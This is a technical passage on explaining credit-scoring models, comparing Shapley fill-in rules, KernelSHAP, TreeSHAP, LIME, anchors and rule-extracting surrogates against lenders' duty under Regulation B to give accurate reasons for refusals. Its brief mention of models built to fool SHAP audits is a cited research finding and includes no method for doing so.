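Independent fill-in, which specialists call interventional, draws the absent features from a set of background records without regard to the applicant's known features. Conditional fill-in draws them from people who resemble the applicant on the known features. Writing $x_S$ for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the absent features, the two rules are

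$$v(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \quad \text{and} \quad v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

They agree when the features are statistically independent, but features in a credit file seldom are.

Suppose the model is $100x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ that the model does not use. The applicant has a value of 1 for both inputs, and the average of each is 0.5.

| Features available | Output, independent fill-in | Output, conditional fill-in |
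|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| $x_1$ only | 100 | 100 |
| $x_2$ only | 50 | 100 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |
| **Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$** | **50 and 0** | **25 and 25** |

The two columns first differ in the third row. Under the independent rule, learning $x_2$ does not change the output, because $x_1$ still takes its average value. Under the conditional rule, the output rises to 100, because $x_1$ must be 1 when $x_2$ is 1. The conditional rule therefore gives the copy, $x_2$, half the credit for the score, even though the model does not use $x_2$ to compute it.

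In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show this with real records. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. The model did not use body mass index. Body mass index received no credit under independent fill-in, but it did under conditional fill-in because it correlates with the features in the model, and the credit of those features fell.

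Independent fill-in is the safer rule for a notice because Regulation B requires a lender to report factors it actually considered or scored. A conditional attribution can list a factor that the model never received, which would be a false statement even if that factor is closely correlated with one the model used. The European Court's requirement to explain the procedure "actually" applied also supports using independent fill-in.

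A validator may instead want an explanation that can give credit to an input the model does not use. If a bank can lawfully add ethnicity to the explanation of a model that does not use it, a large conditional Shapley value for ethnicity would suggest that the model is reconstructing it from other inputs. Chen and colleagues mention this kind of use, but note that a plain correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

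Independent fill-in also creates applicants who cannot exist. Suppose a model uses income, total debts and the ratio of the two. If the software replaces the income but keeps the ratio, the three values no longer agree. The model was not trained on such cases, so its output is an extrapolation, but it is still included in the average. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others (2020), who built models that discriminate against real applicants but show no bias on such artificial records, so that the SHAP values look fair. The rule keeps unused features off the notice, but it therefore cannot guarantee that the remaining ones are in the right order, and Regulation B requires the reasons given to be the principal ones as well as ones that were scored.

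Specialists disagree about which rule is better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, says the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice. It reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the independent rule for almost everything, whereas Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional rule in risk management because the independent rule can give highly correlated features implausibly large values.

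Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that having so many versions makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". The axioms single out one answer only after someone has chosen the value function. Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley, which replaces every absent feature with its value in a single reference case. The first two tables for debts and missed payments use this version, as do Nair and colleagues.

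### Features that overlap

The result of conditional fill-in also depends on which columns of data count as separate features, a weakness that Kumar and colleagues demonstrate algebraically. Suppose the lender buys a second debt ratio from another credit bureau, and it always matches the first. Suppose also that high debts and missed payments are unrelated, and both are so rare that the average applicant is practically one with neither. Before the purchase, the debts get 35 points and the missed payment gets 25. Afterwards, each debt ratio gets 15 and the missed payment gets 30, so the missed payment becomes the top reason even though no applicant's score has changed.

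Nair and colleagues recommend treating closely related features as one. Another refused applicant in their case study has an estimated risk of 85.8%. Three overlapping measures of overdue debt account for 31.3%, 16.6% and 28.9% of the difference, and length of credit history accounts for 26.5%. When the researchers combine the features into five groups, overdue debt accounts for 75.7% and credit history for 30.2%. A negative contribution from account balances offsets most of the excess over 100%.

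The grouped result is much easier to explain, and it doesn't depend on how many versions of the same fact the lender collected. But a group's value can differ from the sum of its inputs' separate values, and here the share for credit history rose by almost four points. A lender should therefore fix the groups before it sees any attributions, because otherwise it could move a reason up or down the list by regrouping.

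### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The exact formula needs an output for every subset of features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, 20 have about a million and 40 have about a trillion. Nair and colleagues consider the direct calculation practical for up to about 20 features. Beyond that, software has to take a sample or use the model's structure.

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's paper, takes a sample, and it works even on a supplier's model that the bank cannot open. For one applicant, it goes through these steps:

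1. It draws a sample of subsets.
2. For each subset, it keeps the applicant's own values for the features in the subset, fills in the rest from background records, runs the model on the results and averages the outputs.
3. It fits a linear regression that predicts those averages from which features were present. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

The regression gives each subset of $|S|$ features the weight

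$$w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

With ten features, a subset of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five. Very small and very large subsets are the most informative because they come closest to showing one feature acting alone or one feature missing. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the regression to match the starting point and the applicant's actual score.

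The example with debts and missed payments is small enough to check by hand. The regression's two coefficients must sum to 60, the total rise in risk over the reference with neither problem. The debts alone raise the risk by 20 points and the missed payment alone by 10, which leaves 30 points to divide. The two subsets with one input each carry the same weight, so the best fit adds 15 points to each coefficient. This gives 35 for the debts and 25 for the missed payment, as before.

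With 2,000 subsets and 100 background records, KernelSHAP evaluates the model 200,000 times for each applicant. A smaller sample takes less computation, but repeating the calculation for the same applicant can then give different values. If two features are as close as 27 and 26 points, the top reason may depend on the random draw, so an auditor needs the random seed and the background records as well as the model to reproduce a notice.

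Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by conditional expectation, but KernelSHAP estimates them by assuming that the features are independent. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the software's results are therefore close to those of a definition that treats the features as independent. Such results suit adverse action notices, but a bank that documents its method from Lundberg and Lee's definition alone will misdescribe what its software computes.

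*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which needs no sampling but works only on trees and sums of trees. When a feature is present, the calculation follows the applicant's own branch, and when it is absent, the calculation follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. The algorithm tracks what proportion of all subsets would reach each endpoint as it descends each tree, so it doesn't have to repeat the calculation for every subset.

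TreeSHAP's running time grows with $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ is the largest number of endpoints in a tree and $D$ is the tree depth. For 500 trees with 64 endpoints and a depth of six, this means about a million steps, compared with about a trillion feature subsets for a model with 40 features. A bank can therefore explain the score of every application it receives, and repeated runs give identical results.

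TreeSHAP is exact, but only under its own fill-in rule, which differs from the two above. A feature that appears in no tree gets a value of zero, as under the independent rule. For the other features, the fill-in depends on where they sit in the tree. For the same 100 applicants as before, two trees can both reproduce the formula for debts and missed payments perfectly, even though one splits on debts first and the other on missed payments first.

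| Fill-in rule | Points for D | Points for M |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 23.4 | 24.3 |
| Conditional | 21.1 | 26.6 |
| TreeSHAP, tree splits on D first | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| TreeSHAP, tree splits on M first | 19.5 | 28.2 |

Every row sums to 47.7, the difference between 70 and the average of 22.3. The two trees give every applicant the same score but produce different top reasons. A large ensemble contains trees with many different orders, which may dilute the effect but doesn't remove it in principle. A bank can avoid the problem by using the interventional variant of TreeSHAP, which applies the independent rule with a stated set of background records. This variant takes longer to run as that set grows.

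This also limits the industry's case for the method. Zest AI calls Shapley's mathematics "the only defensible way to explain how ML models make decisions" and stresses that its methods do not approximate the model. TreeSHAP's arithmetic is exact, but every row in the table is also an exact Shapley calculation, and the white paper's argument gives a lender no way to choose between them.

### Objections to the axioms, and the defenders' reply

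Kumar and colleagues also criticize the axioms themselves. Additivity suits models that add up separate effects, but many models combine features in other ways. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies its features, where the features are independent and average zero. Every feature then gets the same credit, whatever its value. If three features have the values 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each feature gets about 6.67.

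An equal split has some justification, because setting any one of the three inputs to zero would make the whole product zero. But a lender looking for the principal reason would find a three-way tie, whatever the applicant's values. Kumar and colleagues list three axioms, symmetry, dummy and additivity, and quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

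Kumar and colleagues also review studies of how people use SHAP values. In one, many data scientists misunderstood what the values represent but still relied on them to judge whether a model was ready for use. Another found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether a prediction was correct. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the Shapley framework is ill-suited as a general measure of importance, and advise against it except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

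Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, reply that the dispute over fill-in rules does not fatally undermine the method, because each rule suits a different purpose. The independent rule is "true to the model", which suits a refused borrower who wants to know about the lender's model. The conditional rule is "true to the data", which suits a biologist who is looking for the genes behind a disease and is willing to switch models.

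To test this for lending, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the platform LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages, and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell far more when the ranking came from independent fill-in.

The result supports their view, but using a linear model made it almost certain in advance. In such a model, a feature's independent Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to the average. The test clearly shows that the conditional rule can lead applicants to change features that have no effect on the output, but it does not show that the independent rule ranks features well in a boosted ensemble with many interactions, which is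 the kind of model lenders need it for.

### Can a feature with no effect get the credit?

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva began a second line of criticism, based on logic, with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). It is harder to answer than the first because it applies even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. Huang and Marques-Silva call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

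*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, restated here in credit terms with rescaled numbers. A model gives everyone with a short credit history a risk of 20%, whatever their payment record. People with a long history get 25% if they have missed a payment and 5% if they haven't. The four combinations are equally common, so the average risk is 17.5%. An applicant with a short history and a missed payment gets 20%.

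The missed payment makes no difference to this applicant's score, since the model would also give 20% without it. Yet the Shapley calculation attributes all 2.5 points above the average to the missed payment and none to the short history. Adding the short history first raises the risk from 17.5% to 20%, while adding it second lowers the risk from 22.5% to 20%, so the two effects cancel. A lender that gave "delinquent credit" as the reason for this score would be citing a factor that did not affect it.

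To find out how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked every function that turns four yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no answer, except the two that always give the same answer. In 61.7% of these 65,534 functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature ranked highest.

Those percentages count a function as faulty if any one of its 16 possible inputs shows the problem. The problems are less common across all 1,048,544 combinations of function and input. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in 105,184 cases, about one in ten, and takes first place in 1,664, fewer than two in a thousand. Most of these functions are also nothing like a credit model, in which risk usually rises steadily with debts and missed payments. The short-history example needs a feature that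 raises the score for some people and lowers it for others. The critics later built examples with continuous models too, so yes-or-no features can't be the whole explanation, but none of these results show how often the problem occurs at a bank.

A defender can also say that relevance concerns what would guarantee this output, while a Shapley value describes how the output came to differ from the average. A feature that affects the output can still have a value of zero if its effects cancel out. This describes the mathematics fairly but is little help to a lender, because a customer who reads "delinquent credit" on a notice will take it to mean that the missed payment mattered.

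The critics keep Shapley's formula. Létoffé and colleagues change only its value function, which becomes 1 if a set of features is sufficient for the output and 0 if it is not. An irrelevant feature then always gets a score of zero. For the refused applicant with high debts and a missed payment, neither fact alone guarantees the refusal but both together do, so each gets half. This is a reasonable account of the refusal, but it no longer ranks the two reasons. For complex models, the critics' software checks sufficiency only against a sample of cases, so its guarantee does not extend beyond that sample.

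They compared the two methods' rankings of the top five features on 11 datasets, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. For boosted trees on three datasets, the average similarity was between 0.05 and 0.43, depending on the dataset and on whether they ignored the sign of the SHAP values. They describe the results as showing essentially no correlation, which is an overstatement because single decision trees scored between 0.69 and 0.84. The low similarity shows that the choice of value function matters a great deal for boosted trees, but it shows which ranking is right only if one already accepts the critics' definition of relevance.

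Others continue to use these methods despite their flaws. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a post on the blog Mindful Modeler, uses the term "explainability perfectionism" for rejecting a method because nobody has perfectly defined what it measures, and regards most such criticism as guidance for future research. This argument is persuasive for a developer who uses SHAP to look for bugs and can check each suspicion against the model. It is less persuasive for a lender sending a notice, because the applicant can't check the stated reason against the model and the law requires that reason to be accurate.

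### Why an attribution is not a causal claim

Under independent fill-in, "High debts added 35 points" describes a kind of cause and effect inside the model, namely how the output changes when someone changes an input. If a lender's model penalises an applicant's email provider, switching providers lowers the score but does not make the applicant any more likely to repay. Paying down debts may likewise lower the score without making repayment more likely, if high debts tend to appear in the files of people who default because they have lost their jobs.

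An attribution does not predict how much the score would change if an input changed. The refused applicant's debts received 35 points, but paying them down would cut the risk by 50 points, from 70 to 20. The 35 is the average of that change and the 20-point change that the debts would make for someone without a missed payment, although this applicant has missed one.

The sign of a Shapley value can also mislead. Kumar and colleagues give the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where a higher output is better and $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and a person with $x = 1$ scores 2, so their single feature gets a value of +2. This is the maximum score, so any change in $x$ would lower it, but the person might infer from the positive value that a larger $x$ would help.

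Real-life changes also tend to affect several features at once. Someone who pays off a loan with their savings reduces both their debts and their bank balance, and may shorten their credit history if they close the account. Independent fill-in changes the debts and leaves everything else as it was. Conditional fill-in changes the other features too, but according to how they differ between people, which is not the same as how they change when one person acts.

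Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019) to add causal knowledge to the calculation by dropping the symmetry axiom and counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects. A lender that assumed high debts lead to missed payments would reveal the debts first. The debts would then get 20 points and the missed payment 40, measured against the reference with neither problem. The order of the reasons reverses again, this time because of an assumption about borrowers' lives that the lender cannot check by examining its model.

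## Simple models fitted around one decision: LIME and anchors

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) can help estimate how a small change in the applicant's debts would affect the score, which a Shapley value does not predict. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) starts from the idea that a model too complex to summarise as a whole may still behave almost like a straight line near a single case. LIME fits that line, called a local surrogate, and presents its slopes as the reasons for the decision.

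### Fitting the line

The procedure needs only the opaque model's outputs, so it also works on a supplier's model:

1. The software perturbs the applicant's row, creating thousands of synthetic applicants with altered feature values.
2. It runs the opaque model on each of them and records the estimated risk.
3. It weights each synthetic applicant by how close it is to the real one.
4. It selects a few features and fits a weighted linear regression of the risk on those features alone.
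5. It lists the coefficients, largest first. A positive coefficient counts as a reason for higher risk.

Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate $g$, from a family $G$ of simple models, that minimises

$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $f$ is the opaque model, $L$ is the surrogate's error near applicant $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features used. An extra feature must therefore reduce the error by more than it adds to the penalty. In practice, as Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* explains, the user just sets a maximum number of features. For a linear surrogate, the error and the weights are

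$$L = \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where $D$ is the distance between the applicant and the synthetic applicant $z$. The kernel width, $\sigma$, determines how quickly the weights fall with distance. A synthetic applicant at distance $\sigma$ counts 37% as much as an exact copy of the real one, and at twice that distance it counts 2% as much. KernelSHAP fits a similar regression, but its weights are chosen to make the coefficients Shapley values.

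Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers that used at most ten features per case, and it recovered more than 90% of those features on average. They also trained an image classifier to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. Of 27 graduate students, ten trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations and three did afterwards. LIME can expose a crude flaw, but neither test checked whether it ranked the features correctly or gave the right direction for their effects.

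### A reason that changes sign

Suppose a lender's model uses credit utilisation, the share of a credit limit that the borrower has drawn. The estimated risk falls from 30% to 10% as utilisation rises from 0 to 30%, then climbs to 40% at 90% utilisation. An applicant with 20% utilisation has an estimated risk of about 17%. The table shows the slope LIME would report if the synthetic applicants were spread evenly from 0 to 90% utilisation.

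| Kernel width, in points of utilisation | Change in risk per extra point of utilisation |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | −0.67 |
| 10 | −0.57 |
| 20 | −0.30 |
| 30 | −0.08 |
| 40 | +0.04 |
| 60 | +0.13 |
| All weighted evenly | +0.20 |

With a narrow kernel, only the falling part of the curve counts, so higher utilisation appears to reduce the risk. With even weights, the rising part dominates because it covers two-thirds of the range, so higher utilisation appears to increase the risk. Each number is a correct fit to its own neighbourhood. But if the applicant acted on the evenly weighted result and cut their utilisation to 10%, the model's estimate of their risk would rise from 17% to 23%.

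Somewhere between widths of 30 and 40, the slope is zero and utilisation drops out of the explanation. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) warns that a poorly chosen width can make LIME omit a feature that matters to the prediction. Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, found a similar reversal with a random forest trained on simulated data, where the slope was −4.5 at a width of 0.08 and +0.64 at a width of 2. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, saw signs change in a model trained on real wine data.

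There is no generally accepted way to choose the width. Molnar advises trying several and checking whether the explanations make sense, while admitting that this is the best advice available. This is risky for a lender because it favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. LIME's software also reports how well the line fits the weighted samples. That would help here, because the evenly weighted line accounts for only about 40% of the variation in risk, while the narrowest one fits almost perfectly. However, Kopper points out that a line can fit extremely well in a tiny neighbourhood just because there is little in it besides the case itself, so the fit alone cannot determine which width to use.

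Tree ensembles also limit how narrow a useful neighbourhood can be. Their output is constant between one threshold and the next, so a neighbourhood that crosses no threshold has a slope of zero. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, used a width of 0.1 to explain a random forest and got coefficients of zero.

### What the default settings do

The standard software, the *lime* package, fits slopes only if the user changes a setting. By default, it sorts each numerical feature into four bins with equal numbers of people, and the regression uses only whether a synthetic applicant falls in the same bin as the real one. If real applicants' utilisation is spread evenly from 0 to 90%, the lowest bin ends at 22.5%. In a model that simply adds up the effects of its features, a feature's coefficient is the average risk in the applicant's bin minus the average in the other three.

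For the applicant at 20%, this gives about −1 percentage point. An applicant at 25% falls in the next bin and gets about −14, although the model's estimates for the two differ by little more than three points. Everyone in the lowest bin gets the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even though the risk falls from 30% to 15% across that bin. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that explanations depend only on the bins in this way. They also showed that with five bins instead of four, the coefficients for a case in the middle of the range could shrink almost to zero, even for a linear model that used all the features.

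The default neighbourhood is also not very local. The software sets the kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. Under Garreau and von Luxburg's weighting formula, a synthetic applicant in a different bin on every feature still gets 41% of the weight of one that matches on all of them, however many features there are. Garreau and von Luxburg consider wide settings sensible because the coefficients behave erratically at small widths. Kopper prefers the smallest width that gives stable coefficients. This suits a single refusal better, because an explanation fitted with a very wide kernel mostly describes how the model treats applicants in general.

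*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that LIME gives a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, to any feature the model does not use. LIME is therefore unlikely to put an unused factor on a notice, and the same is true of Shapley values with independent fill-in.

### Random draws and impossible applicants

Because LIME draws its synthetic applicants at random, a second run for the same person can produce different coefficients. Gruber warns in *LIME and Sampling* that the differences can be large, and researchers have also measured this instability on credit data. Drawing more samples helps, but halving the noise takes about four times as many. Narrow kernels increase the instability because few samples land near the applicant. With ten features and four bins each, the chance that a synthetic applicant matches the real one on every bin is about one in a million, so the default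 5,000 draws will usually contain no match.

The software also draws each feature separately, ignoring correlations, so it can create a 21-year-old with 30 years of credit history and fit the line partly to the model's output for that person. Shapley values have the same weakness when missing features are filled in independently, and developers can exploit it in the same way to hide a biased model.

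The following remedies each address part of the problem:

| Change to LIME | What it improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the random seed | An auditor can reproduce the explanation | The noise is still there, but nobody sees it |
| Spread the samples more evenly (Latin hypercube sampling) | Less variation between runs | Impossible applicants remain |
| Centre the samples on the applicant | More samples close by | The model's output may barely vary among them |
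| Use the smallest width with stable coefficients | A less arbitrary neighbourhood | Many runs at many widths for each applicant |
| Use a distance measure that needs no kernel width | One setting fewer | Distant samples keep some weight, so the result is less local |
| Average the model's outputs around each sample | Fewer jumps between similar applicants | More queries, and an explanation of a smoothed model |
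| Fit the line to similar real applicants | No impossible people | Too few close matches for unusual files |

Gaudel et al. propose s-LIME, a version of LIME meant to fit well even when the neighbourhood is small. Even with these changes, someone still has to decide how large a neighbourhood the explanation should describe.

A bank could also run LIME alongside SHAP and treat agreement as reassurance. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared the two on a model trained on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. The methods shared eight of their ten most important features, but the model had only 17 inputs, so two random lists of ten would share about six. A lender that reports only the top few reasons also needs the order to be right, and the rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.43, too weak to rule out chance with so few features.

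### Anchors: rules that state where they apply

LIME's coefficients do not show which other cases they apply to, so a reader who learns that low utilisation reduced one applicant's risk cannot tell whether the same holds for the next applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin identified this weakness in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), within months of publishing LIME, and proposed replacing the linear model with an if-then rule. They developed the idea fully in *Anchors* (2018).

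An anchor is a set of conditions that the applicant meets and that almost always fix the model's decision, whatever the other features are. It is a probabilistic version of the sufficient sets that Marques-Silva and Huang use in their criticism of Shapley values. For a rule $A$ and synthetic cases $z$ drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$,

$$\text{precision}(A) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ meets } A\big), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P\big(z \text{ meets } A\big).$$

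Here $f$ outputs a decision, such as "refuse", instead of a score. Precision is how often the model makes the same decision when the rule applies, and coverage is the share of cases to which it applies. The user sets a minimum precision, often 95%, and the software looks for the rule with the most coverage among those that meet this minimum.

The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. The software estimates each candidate's precision by running the model on samples that meet the rule, and takes more samples when the leading candidates are hard to tell apart. It keeps the best few, extends them, and accepts a rule only when the samples establish with 95% confidence (the default) that its precision is high enough.

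The earlier model that refuses only people with both high debts and a missed payment makes a small example. With the same 100 applicants as before, the candidate rules for a refused applicant are:

| If the applicant has | Precision among real applicants | Precision in the software's samples | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no conditions) | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| High debts | 27% | 19% | 37% |
| A missed payment | 53% | 37% | 19% |
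| High debts and a missed payment | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Only the last rule is an anchor. The two precision columns differ because the software takes a random real applicant's row and overwrites only the features named in the rule. It sets the debts to "high" without accounting for how people with high debts miss payments more often. Taking the rest of the row from one person avoids some of the impossible applicants that LIME generates, but the stated precision still differs from the rate an auditor would find in the bank's files.

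### What an auditor can do with a rule

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model of 400 boosted trees to predict which LendingClub loans would go bad. One anchor predicted a bad loan for anyone with a FICO score, a standard US credit score, of 649 or less. Another predicted a good loan for anyone with a score from 649 to 699 who borrowed between $5,400 and $10,000. An auditor can pull every file that meets the first rule, count how many the model rated as bad, and compare the share with the rule's stated precision. An auditor can't check LIME's output this directly, because it does not define which other files it should apply to.

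However, 649 may not be a threshold in the model. The Alan Turing Institute notes that anchors require the software to cut continuous features into bins, which can create arbitrary thresholds.

Simulated users who applied the LendingClub anchors to new loans predicted the boosted trees' output correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 79.9% for those who applied LIME's lines to every loan. In a study with 26 students, those who had seen one anchor for a model that predicts income were right every time they made a prediction, compared with 68% of the time for those who had seen one LIME explanation. But they made predictions only 43% of the time, against 89% for the LIME group. Anchors improved accuracy less reliably than they helped people recognise when they did not know the answer. The two groups were about equally accurate on data about reoffending, and the LIME group was slightly more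 accurate on the income data after a second explanation.

Anchors gain precision by covering fewer cases. The average anchor applied to 28% of loans for the LendingClub trees, and to under 5% of cases for the boosted trees that predicted reoffending. Ribeiro and colleagues could cover only about half of the reoffending cases with ten carefully chosen anchors, so an auditor who wants rules for the whole model needs a different method.

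Coverage tends to be smallest for borderline decisions. The income model gave one person a probability of 57%, just above its dividing line, and the anchor needed conditions on nine of the twelve features shown. A loan applicant with a risk of 23% against a cutoff of 20% could get a similarly long rule. It would be faithful, but it would repeat most of the application without showing which facts mattered most, and the auditor would have few other files to test it on. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may give more insight in such cases.

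Very common decisions have the opposite problem. If a money-laundering model clears 99.5% of accounts, a rule with no conditions predicts "no alert" with 99.5% precision and full coverage but explains nothing. *Anchors on MOOC*, a Carleton College student project, had this problem with data on online courses that 98% of students did not pass. It also notes that a case outside an anchor can still get the same output. A refused borrower who no longer meets their anchor's conditions may therefore be refused again for other reasons.

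## Rules and trees that imitate a whole model

An anchor applies to only some of a lender's decisions. A validator who wants rules for every applicant needs a global surrogate, which imitates the opaque model across all its inputs. Most global surrogates are decision trees or lists of if-then rules. They learn to predict the opaque model's decisions rather than whether borrowers repaid, so a good surrogate also reproduces the model's mistakes.

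Developers can build a surrogate by running the opaque model on thousands of applicants and training a tree to predict its decisions. Like LIME, this method needs only the model's outputs. Developers can instead derive rules from the model's internal parts, but this requires access that a supplier may refuse.

### Training a tree on the model's outputs

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, the classic algorithm for learning a tree from a model's outputs. They wrote it for neural networks, but it would work equally well on a boosted ensemble. For a lending model, it goes through these steps:

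1. It runs the opaque model on the training records and labels each one with the model's decision.
2. It places all the records in a single node, the root of the tree.
3. It picks the unfinished node where a further question could improve fidelity the most.
4. It gathers at least 1,000 cases for that node. If there are too few real records, it makes up applicants who meet every condition on the path to the node, and runs the model on them.
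5. It finds the yes-or-no question that best separates the model's refusals from its approvals, then tries adding further conditions to that question.
6. It creates a branch for each answer. A branch becomes an endpoint if nearly all its cases get the same decision.
7. It returns to step 3 until no unfinished nodes remain or the tree reaches its size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

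In step 3, TREPAN ranks each node $n$ by

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big),$$

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the node. A node that 40% of applicants reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.04. A node that 5% reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.025 and has to wait. The algorithm therefore works on whichever branch contributes most to the overall rate of disagreement, and gives no extra weight to refused applicants.

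The questions in step 5 can take the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions", such as "at least two of these three: high debts, a missed payment, under three years in the job". An ordinary tree would need five questions to express that.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets, none of them financial. They compared it with C4.5, a standard program that trains a tree directly on the true outcomes.

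| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Gene promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on gene promoters was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that C4.5 runs short of records towards the bottom of a tree, whereas TREPAN can always generate more. TREPAN's trees were also smaller. On protein-coding DNA they averaged ten questions, compared with 155 for C4.5, though TREPAN's ten questions contained 36 conditions in total.

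Craven and Shavlik describe the trees as close approximations to the networks. That overstates the match for gene promoters, where the tree disagreed with the network on one case in seven. A validator relying on that tree would have a poor account of the network, even though the tree models the biology fairly accurately.

Two of TREPAN's design choices would cause trouble at a bank. It draws each feature of a made-up applicant separately, so it can query the model about the same kinds of impossible people that LIME creates. It also stops splitting a branch once the sample shows, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of cases there get the same decision. Suppose a money-laundering model flags 0.5% of accounts. A branch where it flags 4%, eight times the average, would count as uniform, and the tree would label every account in it "no alert". A bank can set a stricter threshold, but that makes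 the tree larger.

### Reading rules off the model's parts

Early methods for explaining neural networks treated each internal unit as either on or off and generated rules for when it was on. Craven and Shavlik found that these methods typically produced far too many rules for anyone to understand.

Tree ensembles are easier to convert, because every path through a tree is already a rule. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) merges a random forest into a single tree that gives exactly the same decision for every possible applicant. The forest's thresholds divide all possible applicants into cells, and the forest's decision cannot change within a cell. With 17 features and three thresholds for each, there are about 17 billion cells. The algorithm looks for the shallowest tree that separates cells with different decisions. For a region $R$ of cells, the depth it needs is

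$$\Phi(R) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the forest gives one decision throughout } R, \\ \min_{\text{splits}} \big\{1 + \max(\Phi(R_1), \Phi(R_2))\big\} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two halves that a split creates. The time this takes grows exponentially with the number of features.

One test used 10,459 credit records from FICO, the US credit-scoring company. Each forest had ten trees, with 47 endpoints in total on average. The shallowest single tree that reproduced a forest exactly had 71 endpoints, and a version that minimised endpoints instead had 39. Removing every split that no training record needed reduced the shallowest tree from 71 endpoints to 16 and left its accuracy at 69.7%. The pruned tree matches the forest on the training records but can differ on unusual applicants, whom an auditor may most want to check.

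Credit was one of the easier cases. On breast cancer data, a forest with 61 endpoints became an exact tree with 2,279. All these forests were tiny compared with a bank's ensemble of several hundred deeper trees. The merged tree also reproduces only the forest's decision, not its estimated risk.

Other methods approximate the ensemble by selecting a few of its own decision paths. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) proposes measuring how well such a selection represents a forest by the share of trees that have at least one path in it. This standard is easy to meet, because if every tree has eight endpoints, a list with one path from each tree scores 100% while leaving out seven-eighths of the forest's paths.

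### Rule extraction in credit scoring

Researchers applied these methods to lending long before lenders adopted boosted ensembles. In *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation* (2003), Baesens, Setiono and colleagues extracted rules from neural networks trained on three real credit datasets, so that a credit manager could explain why the network had classed an applicant as good or bad. They also presented the rules as decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with the outcome for each, to let a loan officer look up an applicant's case.

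In *Comprehensible credit scoring models using rule extraction from support vector machines*, Martens and colleagues (2007) studied another opaque model, the support vector machine, which separates good borrowers from bad with a boundary that only a complex mathematical function can describe. They compared several methods of extracting rules from it, including TREPAN, and found that the rules were only slightly less accurate than the model itself.

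Their stated aim was to keep as much of that accuracy as possible, not to explain the machine's decisions. Two models that each classify 75% of applicants correctly can disagree on up to half of them if they make their mistakes on different people. A small loss of accuracy therefore supports using the rules to make decisions, but is little evidence that they explain the original model's decisions.

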